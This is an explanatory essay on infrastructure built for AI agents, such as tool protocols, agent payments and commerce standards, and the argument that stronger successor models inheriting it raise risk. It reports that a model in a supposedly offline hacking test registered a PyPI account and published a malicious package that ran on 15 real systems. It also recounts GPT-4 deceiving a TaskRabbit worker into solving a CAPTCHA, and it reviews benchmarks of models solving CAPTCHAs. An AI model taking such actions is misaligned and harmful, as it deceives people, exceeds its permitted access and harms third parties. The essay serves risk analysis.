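# Infrastructure Built for Weak AI Agents and the Risk When Stronger Agents Inherit It

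## AI agents and the services being built for them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions, such as buying goods or changing files, rather than only answering questions. Since late 2024, technology and payment companies have been building services that let agents call other software, make payments, show whom they are acting for, or read a shop's catalogue without opening the shop's web pages. Today's agents are still limited in many ways, but models improve quickly, and a company can later put a better model into an agent that already has accounts and connections. One argument is that risk therefore builds up in advance, because the better model could use everything already in place from its first day.

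### The parts of an agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots and conventional programs. A chatbot deals only with its user, but an agent deals directly with outside services, such as a flight-booking site, as well as its user. It can also work from vague instructions, while a conventional program needs exact ones. *Agentic Web* (2025) gives an early consumer example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent of July 2025, which could plan a Japanese breakfast and buy the ingredients.

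An agent is built around a model, a neural network that takes in the situation and produces the next step. A model on its own only produces outputs, so developers wrap it in software called scaffolding, which gives it the task, keeps track of earlier steps and passes its outputs on. Some of those outputs are commands to tools, which are separate programs that search the web, edit a document or place an order. Permissions such as passwords, spending limits and rules like "ask me before paying" determine which commands take effect.

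Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, similarly distinguishes between neural networks, tooling and scaffolding, and notes that tooling and scaffolding can greatly increase what a system can do. Chan and colleagues add the concept of an agent instance, one user's running copy with its own history, memory and set of tools. Two instances of the same model can therefore have very different abilities, as when one can only read a calendar and the other holds a company's payment card.

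### Weak agents and successors

Anthony Aguirre is a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. His essay of March 2025 asks governments to prevent the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) until developers can show that they can control it. Since people use "AGI" in many senses, he defines the dangerous kind of system by three properties, each of which can be strong or weak:

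- Autonomy is strong if the system can perform tasks of many steps, or complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. A self-driving car qualifies. OpenAI's GPT-4 does not.
- Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, handles tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, and the protein-structure program AlphaFold does not.
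- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

He thinks the most acute risks come from combining all three properties, so the legal burden rises with the number of properties in which a system is strong. Much of that burden is making a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough.

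| Strong in | Required before training | Required before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | Safety case and independent audits, with national approval |
| All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus controllability and a permanent kill switch |

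A separate limit would prohibit any model that exceeds 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ operations per second when running, until countries agreed to lift the cap.

The word "weak" does its main work in the essay's rules on liability. By default, a developer whose system is highly autonomous, general and capable would answer for any harm it causes, whether or not the developer was at fault. The developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing, among other possible grounds, that the system is weak, which Aguirre glosses as roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks. One of his own examples is a personal assistant that is general and autonomous but limited. (Elsewhere in the essay he lists "weak AI" as a synonym for narrow AI, which is a different thing.)

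A weak agent is a general autonomous agent less skilled than a human expert. Under Aguirre's scheme, which is a proposal and not law, weak agents would be legal but regulated. Because they are strong in two properties, they fall in the third row of the table, which requires registration, a safety case and audits.

The boundary is also less firm than the table suggests. Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on any one of the properties tends to raise the others. In March 2025 he listed OpenAI's o3 model as an example of strong intelligence. Developers have released more capable models since, so an agent running on a current one may well be expert at programming but mediocre at shopping, and whether it counts as weak depends on the task.

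A successor is a more capable model that replaces the model in a weak agent and gets the same tools, accounts and permissions. This is possible because the model is separate from the other parts of the agent. For example, changing the model does not cancel the agent's payment card.

### Agent infrastructure and its layers

Chan and colleagues define agent infrastructure as shared systems and protocols that sit outside the agent and mediate its dealings with the world around it, including the effects it can have. They compare it to the traffic lights and roundabouts that make roads safer, and compare changing the agent itself to training drivers. Their definition excludes systems an agent needs just to run, such as memory and cloud computing. The infrastructure they list is mostly safeguards and means of coordination, such as ways to link an agent to a legal person or undo its actions.

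Their framing is about mediation, which fits some commercial systems awkwardly. A payment network that accepts agents shapes their interactions, but its first effect is to let them buy things. The term is therefore used more broadly here, to mean shared systems and protocols outside the agent that shape how it deals with services, people and other agents, whether they provide access or oversight. Many products provide both. For example, a card with a spending limit gives an agent money and limits how much it can spend.

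It helps to divide this infrastructure into five layers, though real products often straddle them.

The tool layer connects an agent to other software. Its best-known standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets any compatible model call any compatible tool. Anthropic released it in November 2024.

Card companies let an agent pay from its owner's account within limits the owner sets. The x402 protocol, which Coinbase launched in May 2025, lets software pay in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar) without opening an account with the seller.

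The identity layer lets others see which agent they are dealing with and who authorised it. ERC-8004, a draft standard from August 2025, proposes public registries on a blockchain for an agent's identity, its clients' feedback and outside checks on its work. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent records what a cardholder allowed an agent to buy.

The communication layer lets agents from different makers coordinate. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) lists several protocols for this, including Google's Agent2Agent (A2A).

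The last layer consists of machine-readable services, where a business describes what it offers in a form that software can parse. Microsoft's NLWeb, for example, gives a website a natural-language interface and also makes the site available as an MCP server, so it belongs to the tool layer as well.

Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, maps the standards for tools, payment and identity and points out that none determines who gets a resource when many agents want the same one. The standards cover whether an agent can reach a resource, pay for it and identify itself. Aldridge has a stake in this claim, having proposed a mechanism to fill the gap, but the observation also holds for the purchase below, where the shop sells to whoever asks.

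### One purchase through the layers

*Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) uses a small flower shop to demonstrate Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for machine-readable shopping. The demonstration shows how the layers connect.

Suppose an owner asks an agent to order roses. The agent first fetches a file the shop publishes at a fixed place on its site. The file lists what the shop supports (checkout, discounts and fulfilment) and which payment services it accepts, including Shop Pay and Google Pay. Because every shop on the protocol uses the same format, nobody has to write code specifically for this florist.

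Next the agent requests a checkout session for one bouquet, giving the buyer's name and email address. In the demonstration the request travels over an ordinary web interface, but a shop can offer the same checkout function as an MCP tool. The agent does not state a price, so the shop's server looks it up and returns a total of $35.00. The agent then sends a discount code, and the server takes off 10 percent, which brings the total to $31.50.

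The agent identifies itself in each request by attaching a link to its profile and a signature, which a shop could use to check who is asking. In the demonstration, the signature is only a placeholder, the word "test". The request has fields for the buyer, the goods and the agent's profile, but none for how skilled the model behind the agent is.

The demonstration stops before any money moves. In a live sale, the agent would use one of the payment services on the shop's list. UCP is also compatible with Google's Agent Payments Protocol, and Handa and Gupta write that cryptographic proof of the user's consent backs every authorisation. The owner's limits would apply here as well. The example doesn't use the communication layer, since the florist runs a plain server, but a shop with its own sales agent could conduct the exchange over A2A. According to Google's guide for merchants, UCP also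 covers customer support after the sale.

### Who is building, and why

Google developed UCP with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, and published it on January 11, 2026. More than 20 companies endorsed it, including Visa, Mastercard and Stripe. The stated reason for the protocol is that, without a common standard, each business must build a separate connection to every assistant or app through which people might shop. Google calls the protocol neutral, and shops remain the legal sellers. But Google can earn from the standard without owning it, because its own version puts the sale inside Google's search and its Gemini assistant, takes payment through Google Pay, and requires the shop to have a Google Merchant Center account.

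Agents appeal to card networks because they bring a new kind of transaction. On June 10, 2026, Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines with more than 30 partners, including Cloudflare, Coinbase and Stripe. It is meant for payments that software makes continuously, some worth fractions of a cent. In the company's example, an entrepreneur tells an agent to set up an online flower shop, and that one request leads the agent to make a series of payments for a domain name, hosting and images within a fixed budget. In September Mastercard (2026) added tools that help merchants make their products discoverable to agents.

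Fear of arriving late matters at least as much, and it gives companies good reason to build before customers ask. On September 17, 2026, Mastercard introduced a virtual card that lets an agent buy things online without asking each time. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, quotes Phil Bruno of the payments company ACI Worldwide, who called the contest "a land grab for infrastructure standards". He reasoned that whoever sets the standards can keep the resulting commerce for decades.

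In September, most customers were not asking for AI agents to shop for them. Sataua reports a survey, commissioned by ACI Worldwide, in which only 7 percent of American and British fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance, and more than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them at all. Fashion may be where shoppers are least willing to delegate, since choosing the clothes is part of the pleasure. A month later, *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) quoted Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, describing "a bit of a turning point", which he credited to the sudden popularity of personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots.

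The two reports can be reconciled, because many people can use shopping agents without many agents spending on their own authority. Muse, as Sataua described it in September, could find products and go through the checkout, but it left the final approval to the user. The larger forecasts also do not separate purchases that users approve from those that agents make on their own authority. *AI agents are learning to spend money* (Adebayo, 2026) cites McKinsey's estimate that agents could "mediate" $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer commerce by 2030. "Mediate" could include both kinds of purchase.

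The industry is not settling on one system either. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants to stop waiting for a single protocol to win, because one probably won't. For the next few years at least, a shop that wants agents as customers will likely support several overlapping standards.

### The case for rebuilding services around agents

These services also have a technical rationale, which researchers set out before most of the products existed. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers are solving the wrong problem when they train agents to use interfaces made for people. An agent that works from screenshots misses whatever the page hides, such as the entries in a closed menu. Reading the page's underlying code avoids this, but the code includes a lot of detail needed only to display the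 page and can exceed a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). At the 2025 price of $2 per million tokens, reading that much at each step of a 20-step task would cost about $40. This was close to a worst case even then, and it is a poor guide to current costs. The interfaces that websites offer to programmers cost less to read, but they typically allow far fewer actions than the page does.

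Lù and colleagues propose an Agentic Web Interface, a standard way to present websites to agents. They offer principles but no prototype. They argue for it partly on safety grounds. An agent inside someone's browser may have access to saved passwords and card numbers, and an agent that calls a site's internal interface with a privileged key can bypass password prompts and two-factor authentication.

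Bandara and colleagues go further and want to change the rules of access. Many websites now block automated visitors outright or screen them out with puzzles that only humans are supposed to solve. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries a sizeable share of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers unless a site permits them. To explain the hostility, Bandara and colleagues cite a mid-2025 Cloudflare figure that Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back. But that figure describes a program that collects pages in bulk, and a site owner could reasonably object to that while welcoming an agent that has come to buy something. Companies with products to sell also complain that payment systems shut agents out. In Mastercard's June announcement, the head of Sapiom, a start-up that runs agents, said that "payment rails designed for humans cannot authorize an agent".

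Bandara and colleagues favour letting an agent inherit the access rights of the person it represents. Sites would ask agents to identify themselves and would limit the rate of their requests instead of blocking them. Because an agent's rights would depend on whom it acts for, a stronger successor would have the same rights as the weak agent it replaced. The interface that Lù and colleagues describe leaves more room for limits. A site could allow an agent more actions than its API does but fewer than a human visitor has, and the user could pause the agent partway through a task.

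## The argument that infrastructure built now raises later risk

An overhang is a stock of unused resources that lets a later advance in one input have a sudden, large effect. The worry is that agent infrastructure could become an overhang, because companies build it for weak agents and a stronger successor could then get far more out of it than anyone planned for. The idea comes from an older debate about computer hardware, and the objections from that debate only partly apply to agent infrastructure.

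### Overhang in hardware

*Hardware overhang*, a reference page by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes an unused stock of computers. By the time anyone writes the software for a powerful AI system, there are enough computers to run many of them, so the first such system quickly becomes many. If the software comes first instead, while hardware is still expensive, powerful systems stay rare for a while.

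The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to argue that AI might go from human level to far beyond it very quickly. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary and discussion for an online reading group, gives his model as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance because a project can scale up by buying more machines. Spare "content" does too, since an AI that learns to read well could take in the whole internet. In a later chapter, which *Superintelligence 27* summarises, Bostrom adds that more hardware progress probably means a larger overhang of spare hardware when machine intelligence arrives, and therefore a faster intelligence explosion.

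The term's meaning has changed since then. *Taboo “compute overhang”* says that researchers use it in several incompatible senses, and suggests that the best definition is the extent to which developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. Much of the recent debate is about pausing AI development. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists overhang among the ways a pause could backfire, since hardware and algorithms could keep improving during the pause and AI could then advance explosively when it ends.

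Critics mostly doubt that anyone would leave such a useful stock unused. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that a promising AI would already be running near the limit of the available hardware, so Bostrom has to assume that researchers would "leave money on the table". A member of the reading group made the same point about content, arguing that an AI able to read the internet would probably have read most of it by the time it became that capable. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues instead that a pause would reduce investment in hardware, research and people all at once, so no single input would get far ahead of the others.

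The idea has little historical support. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for cases where an outside event paused a technology, its inputs kept improving, and growth then caught up. It finds no good examples. The closest is the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 when the war diverted industry. During the pause, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and two years of very rapid progress followed, but the record did not quite return to its old trend.

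The objection that companies wouldn't leave profitable resources unused is weaker for agent infrastructure than for spare hardware, because the infrastructure doesn't have to sit idle. Weak agents can use their payment cards and tool connections every day. A more skilled agent could do more with the same cards and connections, but a company can't exploit those further uses early, however profitable they would be, because it doesn't have the model. The search through old graphs is also less relevant here, because it was a search for pauses and the argument about agents doesn't need one. But the land speed record is still a fair analogy, because the aircraft industry developed the engine for its own reasons and the racers got it ready-made.

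One objection to the idea of an overhang also applies to agents. Someone in the reading group suggested that an AI might be unable to use a resource at all until it reached some level of ability, then conceded that the jump in ability would itself need explaining. If models improve in small steps, and each step lets agents do only a little more, then there is no sudden change and "overhang" is the wrong word.

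### Capability overhang and growth in exposure

In a capability overhang, a model can already do things that nobody has got it to do, for lack of good instructions or tools. Reed, in notes to a recorded interview, reports a related idea called "product overhang", in which current models are so far from full adoption that society could spend years learning to use them even if all training stopped. In both cases people and tools have to catch up with the model, whereas in an infrastructure overhang the infrastructure already supports more than the model can do. Capability and infrastructure overhangs can exist at once for different tasks. For example, an agent may be too clumsy to make much use of its payment card, while its permissions keep it from using all of its programming ability.

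With ordinary growth in exposure, harm rises roughly in proportion to use, even if models never improve again. For example, if a million more people give their card details to shopping agents, more purchases will go wrong. The test for an overhang is to change only the model while keeping the accounts and connections fixed. If harm then rises by much more than the same change of model would have caused without those accounts and connections, the infrastructure had created latent risk.

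### The five premises

Applied to agents, the argument needs five premises:

1. Permitting weak agents causes companies to invest in agent infrastructure.
2. The infrastructure widens the agents' action space, the set of actions that their tools and permissions let them take in the world.
3. Successors inherit this action space without anyone making a new decision to grant it.
4. The capability of successors rises faster than safeguards adapt.
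5. Successors could not easily get the same access in another way.

No one seems to have published all five together as a single argument, though most have appeared separately, often to support a different conclusion.

The most detailed case that infrastructure widens agents' action space is in *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025), which supports widening it. They describe an imaginary entrepreneur who turns a sales dashboard into an online product. He has to register a domain name, rent servers and set up payments, and at nearly every stage he fills in a form meant for a person. To buy the domain, he also enters a code sent to his phone. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino argue that such requirements keep agents out of digital markets and that it is crucial to deal with them early. (Both work at Fewsats, a company with a stake in the matter.) If these requirements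 hold agents back as much as they claim, removing them would expand what agents can do by a similar amount.

Agents in 2024 sometimes failed at simple tasks, but *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) warns against discounting further improvement. When no human supervises each step, an agent can take several consequential actions before anyone notices, and the user's expertise no longer limits what the agent can achieve. The paper also helps explain why access tends to stay in place once granted, since stopping an agent may cause further failures or put its user at a disadvantage against competitors.

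The later paper by Chan and colleagues comes close to saying that stronger agents will inherit infrastructure built now, but counts this as a benefit. They write that work on infrastructure now "can prepare society for the adoption of more advanced agents". This is reasonable for most of what they propose, such as identity checks and ways to undo an agent's actions, but it is less reassuring about a payment card, which a stronger agent would also inherit.

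Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, are well-known defenders of the idea that capability could advance faster than adaptation. A page on the book's website, *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, argues that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual by human standards, but still too quick for other animals to adapt meaningfully.

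More people doubt the fifth premise than defend it. Chan and colleagues observe that unreliable agents and the lack of recourse when things go wrong could hold back beneficial uses but do little to deter a motivated criminal. In the reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter suggested that a sufficiently intelligent system could earn or steal the resources it lacked.

### An illustrative example

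Some invented numbers show how the premises work together. Suppose a harmful task has ten steps. Eight need skill, such as writing a convincing message, and two need access, such as opening an account and making a payment. The agent has to pass every step, and the steps are independent. If *s* is the chance of passing each skill step and *a* the chance of passing each access step, then

chance of success = s⁸ × a²

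Suppose the weak agent has a 70% chance of passing each skill step and its successor has a 97% chance. Suppose also that infrastructure raises the chance of passing each access step from 30% to 95%.

| | Without infrastructure | With infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 0.5% | 5% |
| Successor | 7% | 71% |

The infrastructure makes success about ten times as likely for either agent. Because the weak agent's chance of success is very small to begin with, this adds less than 5 percentage points for it, compared with about 64 for the successor. Anyone who measures the danger while agents are weak will find the smaller increase. The larger one appears when the new model arrives, even though the infrastructure hasn't changed.

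The table also shows the two kinds of overhang. If companies build infrastructure for weak agents and then switch to a strong model, the chance of success rises from 5 to 71 percent. In a capability overhang, the strong model comes first, and the chance rises from 7 to 71 percent when the infrastructure is added.

How much the other four premises matter depends on the fifth, that the successor is no better than the weak agent at getting access for itself. If the successor instead has a 0.9 chance of passing each access step unaided, perhaps because it can operate ordinary websites as a person would, it succeeds 63 percent of the time without special infrastructure, and the infrastructure adds only about 7 percentage points. If its unaided chance is 0.6 per step, it succeeds 28 percent of the time, and infrastructure still more than doubles that.

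The example leaves out retries. If nobody notices failed attempts, a weak agent with infrastructure has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 13 tries. Without infrastructure, it would need more than 130 tries for the same chance. Easy repetition therefore shifts some of the risk to the earlier period when agents are weak. The example also leaves out new safeguards. An approval step that caught nine in ten attempts, regardless of the agent's skill, would reduce the successor's chance of success to 7 percent, the same as without the infrastructure.

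### Whether ordinary automation would have produced the same systems

Businesses were connecting programs to one another long before language models. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino themselves point out that firms increasingly rely on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use another. Chan and colleagues note that some agent infrastructure could extend existing systems, such as the identity checks banks must run on customers and the login standard many sites share. Cheap payments between machines would also be useful without agents. A conventional program that buys weather data by the request could use x402, or the Mastercard service for payments worth fractions of a cent.

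The common tool formats are harder to explain without agents. A programmer has to write each connection between conventional programs anyway, so without agents a florist would have little reason to describe its checkout in a form that unfamiliar software can interpret on its own. The timing also points to agents, since MCP, x402, ERC-8004 and UCP all appeared between November 2024 and January 2026, although APIs had been common for decades.

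This is good evidence that agents caused much of the investment, but weaker evidence that *permission for weak agents* caused it. Few of the shoppers in ACI Worldwide's survey wanted agents that buy without approval, so companies are building largely for agents and customers they expect to have later. If a law delayed weak agents but companies still expected to sell strong ones in a few years, some might build the infrastructure anyway.

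Two critiques of the hardware overhang argument unintentionally support the premise here. AI Impacts argues that emerging technologies depend on hype, and that even a temporary ban would drive away venture capital quickly and talent more slowly. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* includes "supporting infrastructure" among the things that would lose investment in a pause, though it discusses AI development in general, not payment cards for agents. If investment is this sensitive to the law, allowing weak agents probably does bring infrastructure sooner. The premise looks fairly strong for tool protocols and machine-readable shops, but agents more likely sped up payment and identity systems that were already coming.

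### The speed of capability growth

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test set in unfamiliar environments that the player has to work out. When the test launched, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that humans could solve every environment and that leading AI models scored under 1 percent. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent. Astra also scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so changing what surrounded the model raised its score by almost 30 points.

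Success can rise this steeply even when the underlying ability improves gradually. In the ten-step example, with infrastructure in place, suppose the chance of passing each skill step improves from 0.7 to 0.8, then 0.9, then 0.97. Success on the whole task rises from 5 percent to 15, 39 and 71 percent. This answers much of the objection that gradual progress in models can only have gradual effects. AI Impacts describes something similar in optical cables. Most generations of cable needed one significant design change, but one generation needed three at once, so it came later and then brought faster growth.

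The models themselves also seem to be improving faster. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the independent evaluator METR used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up likely comes from AI helping with the research. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, also from November, METR analysed how well OpenAI's base models predict unseen code from the company. The models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

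These findings are limited evidence about agents. The first assessment covers a single company, which redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Well-specified tasks are also easier to improve on than messy ones, such as a long fraud against a suspicious bank. Predicting code is even less like anything an agent does with a payment card. Even so, it would be strange to plan on agents staying weak for long.

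The premise compares two speeds, but these figures measure only one. There seems to be no similar measure of how fast safeguards adapt, and some safeguards don't need to adapt. A card with a $50 limit stops an agent from spending $51 on it, however capable the agent is. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* makes the equivalent point about training, that if a limit on computing power is stable and nobody can evade it, the overhang behind it doesn't matter.

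Other safeguards work only because agents are clumsy or a person has time to notice a mistake. These get weaker as models improve, and replacing them can be slow when many companies have to agree on the replacement. Chan and colleagues point out that an ID for agents is useful only if other parties recognise it, while a tool for overseeing an agent or reversing its actions helps even if few firms adopt it. Companies may also have to build a shared safeguard more than once because several overlapping standards are in use. The two sets of ARC-AGI-3 scores were eight months apart, which is a short time for companies to do this work. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for safeguards that depend on wide adoption, but weak for fixed limits that one bank or one owner can enforce alone.

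### Finding faults while agents are weak

Supporters of gradual deployment draw the opposite lesson from rapid progress. If strong agents are coming soon, they argue, people should practice with weak ones first. Bostrom sees it as a disadvantage of a pause that the world would miss the chance to learn from weaker AI systems and adapt to them. Similarly, if infrastructure is built while agents are weak, shops and banks can find the holes in their systems before many agents can exploit them. If companies held the infrastructure back while models kept improving, they would risk facing the jump from 7 to 71 percent without that experience. In the example, 1,000 attempts by weak agents produce about 52 successes with infrastructure and about 5 without it. Building early therefore gives people roughly ten times as many incidents to learn from, most of them presumably small.

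How much they learn depends on where in the task the agents fail. If the two access steps come at the end, only about 6 percent of the weak agent's attempts reach them, compared with 78 percent of the successor's. A bank could run its checks for a year, see very little fraud by agents, and conclude that the checks work when hardly anything has tested them. If the access steps come first, every attempt tests them, and the case for gradual deployment is much stronger. In either case, deliberate testing by skilled people could fill some of the gap.

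Some faults also take a long time to show. Chan, Ezell and colleagues imagine an agent that screens and interviews job applicants, decides whom to hire and then reviews how the new employees perform. If the agent is biased, the bias may become visible only across many companies, and by then it may be deeply entrenched.

The If Anyone Builds It site is more dismissive, calling the case for learning by gradual exposure practically a non sequitur because producing AIs sooner does not teach anyone how to make them care about what their designers want. It adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. Altman's conduct is a reason to doubt his sincerity, but it has little bearing on whether the argument is right. The first objection is serious for anyone who hopes that practice will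 make the models themselves safe. It matters less for infrastructure, where many of the faults are ordinary. For example, a payment service that discovers it has not been enforcing its spending limits can start enforcing them without knowing anything about the model's goals.

But it has to be willing to make the fix, and that may get harder with time. A stricter limit or an extra approval step is a small nuisance when a few customers use agents to buy flowers, but the same change could interrupt a firm's business once the firm relies on agents to pay its suppliers.

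## Obstacles that slow automated harm by accident

Much agent infrastructure exists to remove small nuisances, such as web forms that only a person can fill in. Most of these nuisances have nothing to do with safety, but some keep certain kinds of abuse rare by making them take too much time or money to be worthwhile. A company that removes a nuisance may therefore remove a protection that nobody had recognized as one.

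### Explicit and latent constraints

*Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007), an essay on privacy law, calls this accidental protection a latent structural constraint. The essay starts from Lawrence Lessig's idea that law, markets, social norms and the physical or technical state of the world all restrain people by making some conduct more burdensome. Surden calls the physical and technical restraints structural constraints and sorts them by whether anyone intended them. An explicit structural constraint is a barrier that someone built on purpose, such as a fence around a field or encryption on a file. A latent one is a burden that nobody designed as a safeguard but that keeps some unwanted conduct rare.

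Surden's simplest example is a closed bag. People expect its contents to stay private because onlookers can't see through it from a distance, so no legislature has had to forbid looking. Surden then considers radio tags, tiny chips on shop goods that a scanner can detect through a wall or a briefcase. If most goods carried them, anyone with a scanner could find out what was in the bag even if it stayed closed.

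Paper court records are closer to the case of agents. These public files sometimes contained social security numbers and financial details, but anyone looking for them had to visit the records office, request the files from a clerk and go through thousands of pages. Searchable records on public websites removed most of that work, even where the rules about who could see the files stayed the same.

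Surden argues that this kind of protection can disappear suddenly. A driver can break a speed limit by a little and risk a small fine, but a car whose computer caps its speed at 100 miles per hour either enforces the cap or doesn't. He also writes of "slow erosion", which is not entirely consistent with a sudden loss. The two descriptions are compatible if the obstacle weakens gradually and the conduct becomes common only once the obstacle is weak enough to overcome. Surden also explains that policymakers tend to notice late because, as long as something is stopping the conduct, they have little reason to find out what it is.

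### Delays that engineers chose

Some systems are slow on purpose. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) describes a stock exchange, IEX, that delays every order by 350 microseconds by sending it through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, to counter the side effects of high-frequency trading. An iPhone similarly locks its user out for longer after each wrong passcode. Ohm and Frankle recognise such cases by separating a basic technical problem from a harder one that involves human values. For IEX, the basic problem is trading shares electronically, and the coil makes sense only as an attempt to solve the harder problem of trading them fairly, though high-frequency traders argue that IEX is the unfair one.

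People who add friction on purpose know what it is for. If traders found a way to profit despite IEX's 350-microsecond delay, IEX would have a reason to look for a better one. The clerk who fetched court files also delayed people, but only as a side effect of the job, so a court could put its records online without anyone deciding whether to keep the delay. Sometimes people do notice that an obstacle is gone and try to rebuild it. Copying a book or a record used to be laborious, and Surden interprets the digital locks that publishers later added as an attempt to recreate that difficulty.

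### Checkouts, calls, forms and accounts

Many of the obstacles that agents meet online and offline mix accident and design.

| Obstacle | Usual reason for it | Abuse it also slows |
|---|---|---|
| Manual checkout | The shop built its pages for human buyers | Buying up scarce goods in bulk |
| Phone call | Staff already answered the phone | Mass bookings that nobody means to keep |
| Paper form | The office needs a signed record | Flooding the office with claims |
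| Account sign-up | The company wants a customer record and some security | Fake accounts in large numbers |
| Rate limit | The site protects its servers and blocks password guessing | Copying the whole site |
| CAPTCHA | The site wants to keep out simple bots | Abuse by capable agents, where they still fail the puzzle |

Checkouts, phone calls and paper forms are mostly latent constraints. A florist who takes orders by phone, for example, isn't trying to keep programs out. Account sign-up can combine latent constraints with deliberate barriers. In the domain purchase that Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino imagine, the form is mainly paperwork, but the code sent to the buyer's phone is a security measure. A full identity check is a designed barrier that is much harder to get past.

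Rate limits are designed too, but the number often depends on an assumption about people. Suppose a site allows 60 page requests a minute because no human reads faster than that. If the owner then decides to welcome agents, which might compare hundreds of pages for one customer, the owner will have to raise the limit. The site still has a rate limit, but it is looser because it is no longer based on human speed. Bandara and colleagues want sites to slow agents down instead of blocking them, which makes it important for each site to choose its limit carefully.

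In a recent incident, sign-up requirements slowed a strong agent but did not stop it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that was supposed to have no internet connection but did. The model, Claude Mythos 5, set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To register an account it needed an email address, which required a phone number, and it failed to get the money for one. It took a lot of effort, but the model eventually registered and uploaded the package. PyPI's security systems removed it about an hour later, after 15 real systems had run it.

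The sign-up requirements had little to do with malicious software, and together they only delayed the model. The automatic removal addressed the harm directly, but too late for those 15 systems. Lack of money also slowed the model at one step, which an agent with a working payment card might have passed much sooner.

### How well models solve CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to tell humans from programs. According to the United Nations University, the search engine AltaVista deployed the first known one in 1997 to stop bots from submitting junk web addresses, and spam fell by 95 percent. CAPTCHAs are a hard case for Surden's distinction. Their designers meant them as barriers, but Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* points out that they were designed against scripts that operate very differently from people. A modern agent can read the instructions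 and work a real browser. If it still fails, that is partly because models happen to be bad at tasks like dragging a puzzle piece into place, so part of the protection is accidental.

In the best-known story about AI and CAPTCHAs, OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4, during a safety test, had persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve one for it by claiming to have a vision impairment. Today's models generally attempt the puzzles themselves, and researchers have measured how often they succeed.

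*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) provided an early baseline by testing agents in a real browser on 225 puzzles of 20 types, including sliding pieces and clicking icons in order. Later in 2025, Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested agents on Google's reCAPTCHA v2, the familiar grid of traffic lights and crosswalks. It ran 75 trials, and the instructions allowed an agent up to five puzzles in each. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten families of puzzles. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct comparison between people and models, giving both the same 4,000 puzzles through the same interface.

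| Test | Humans | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, May 2025 | 93.3% | 40% (o3, the best of nine) |
| Roundtable, late 2025 | Not tested | 60% (Claude Sonnet 4.5), 56% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 28% (GPT-5) |
| Song and colleagues, June 2026 | No comparison | 90% (Claude Opus 4.6, the best of eight) |
| Zhang and colleagues, September 2026 | 94.1% | 49.4% to 69.2% (three models) |

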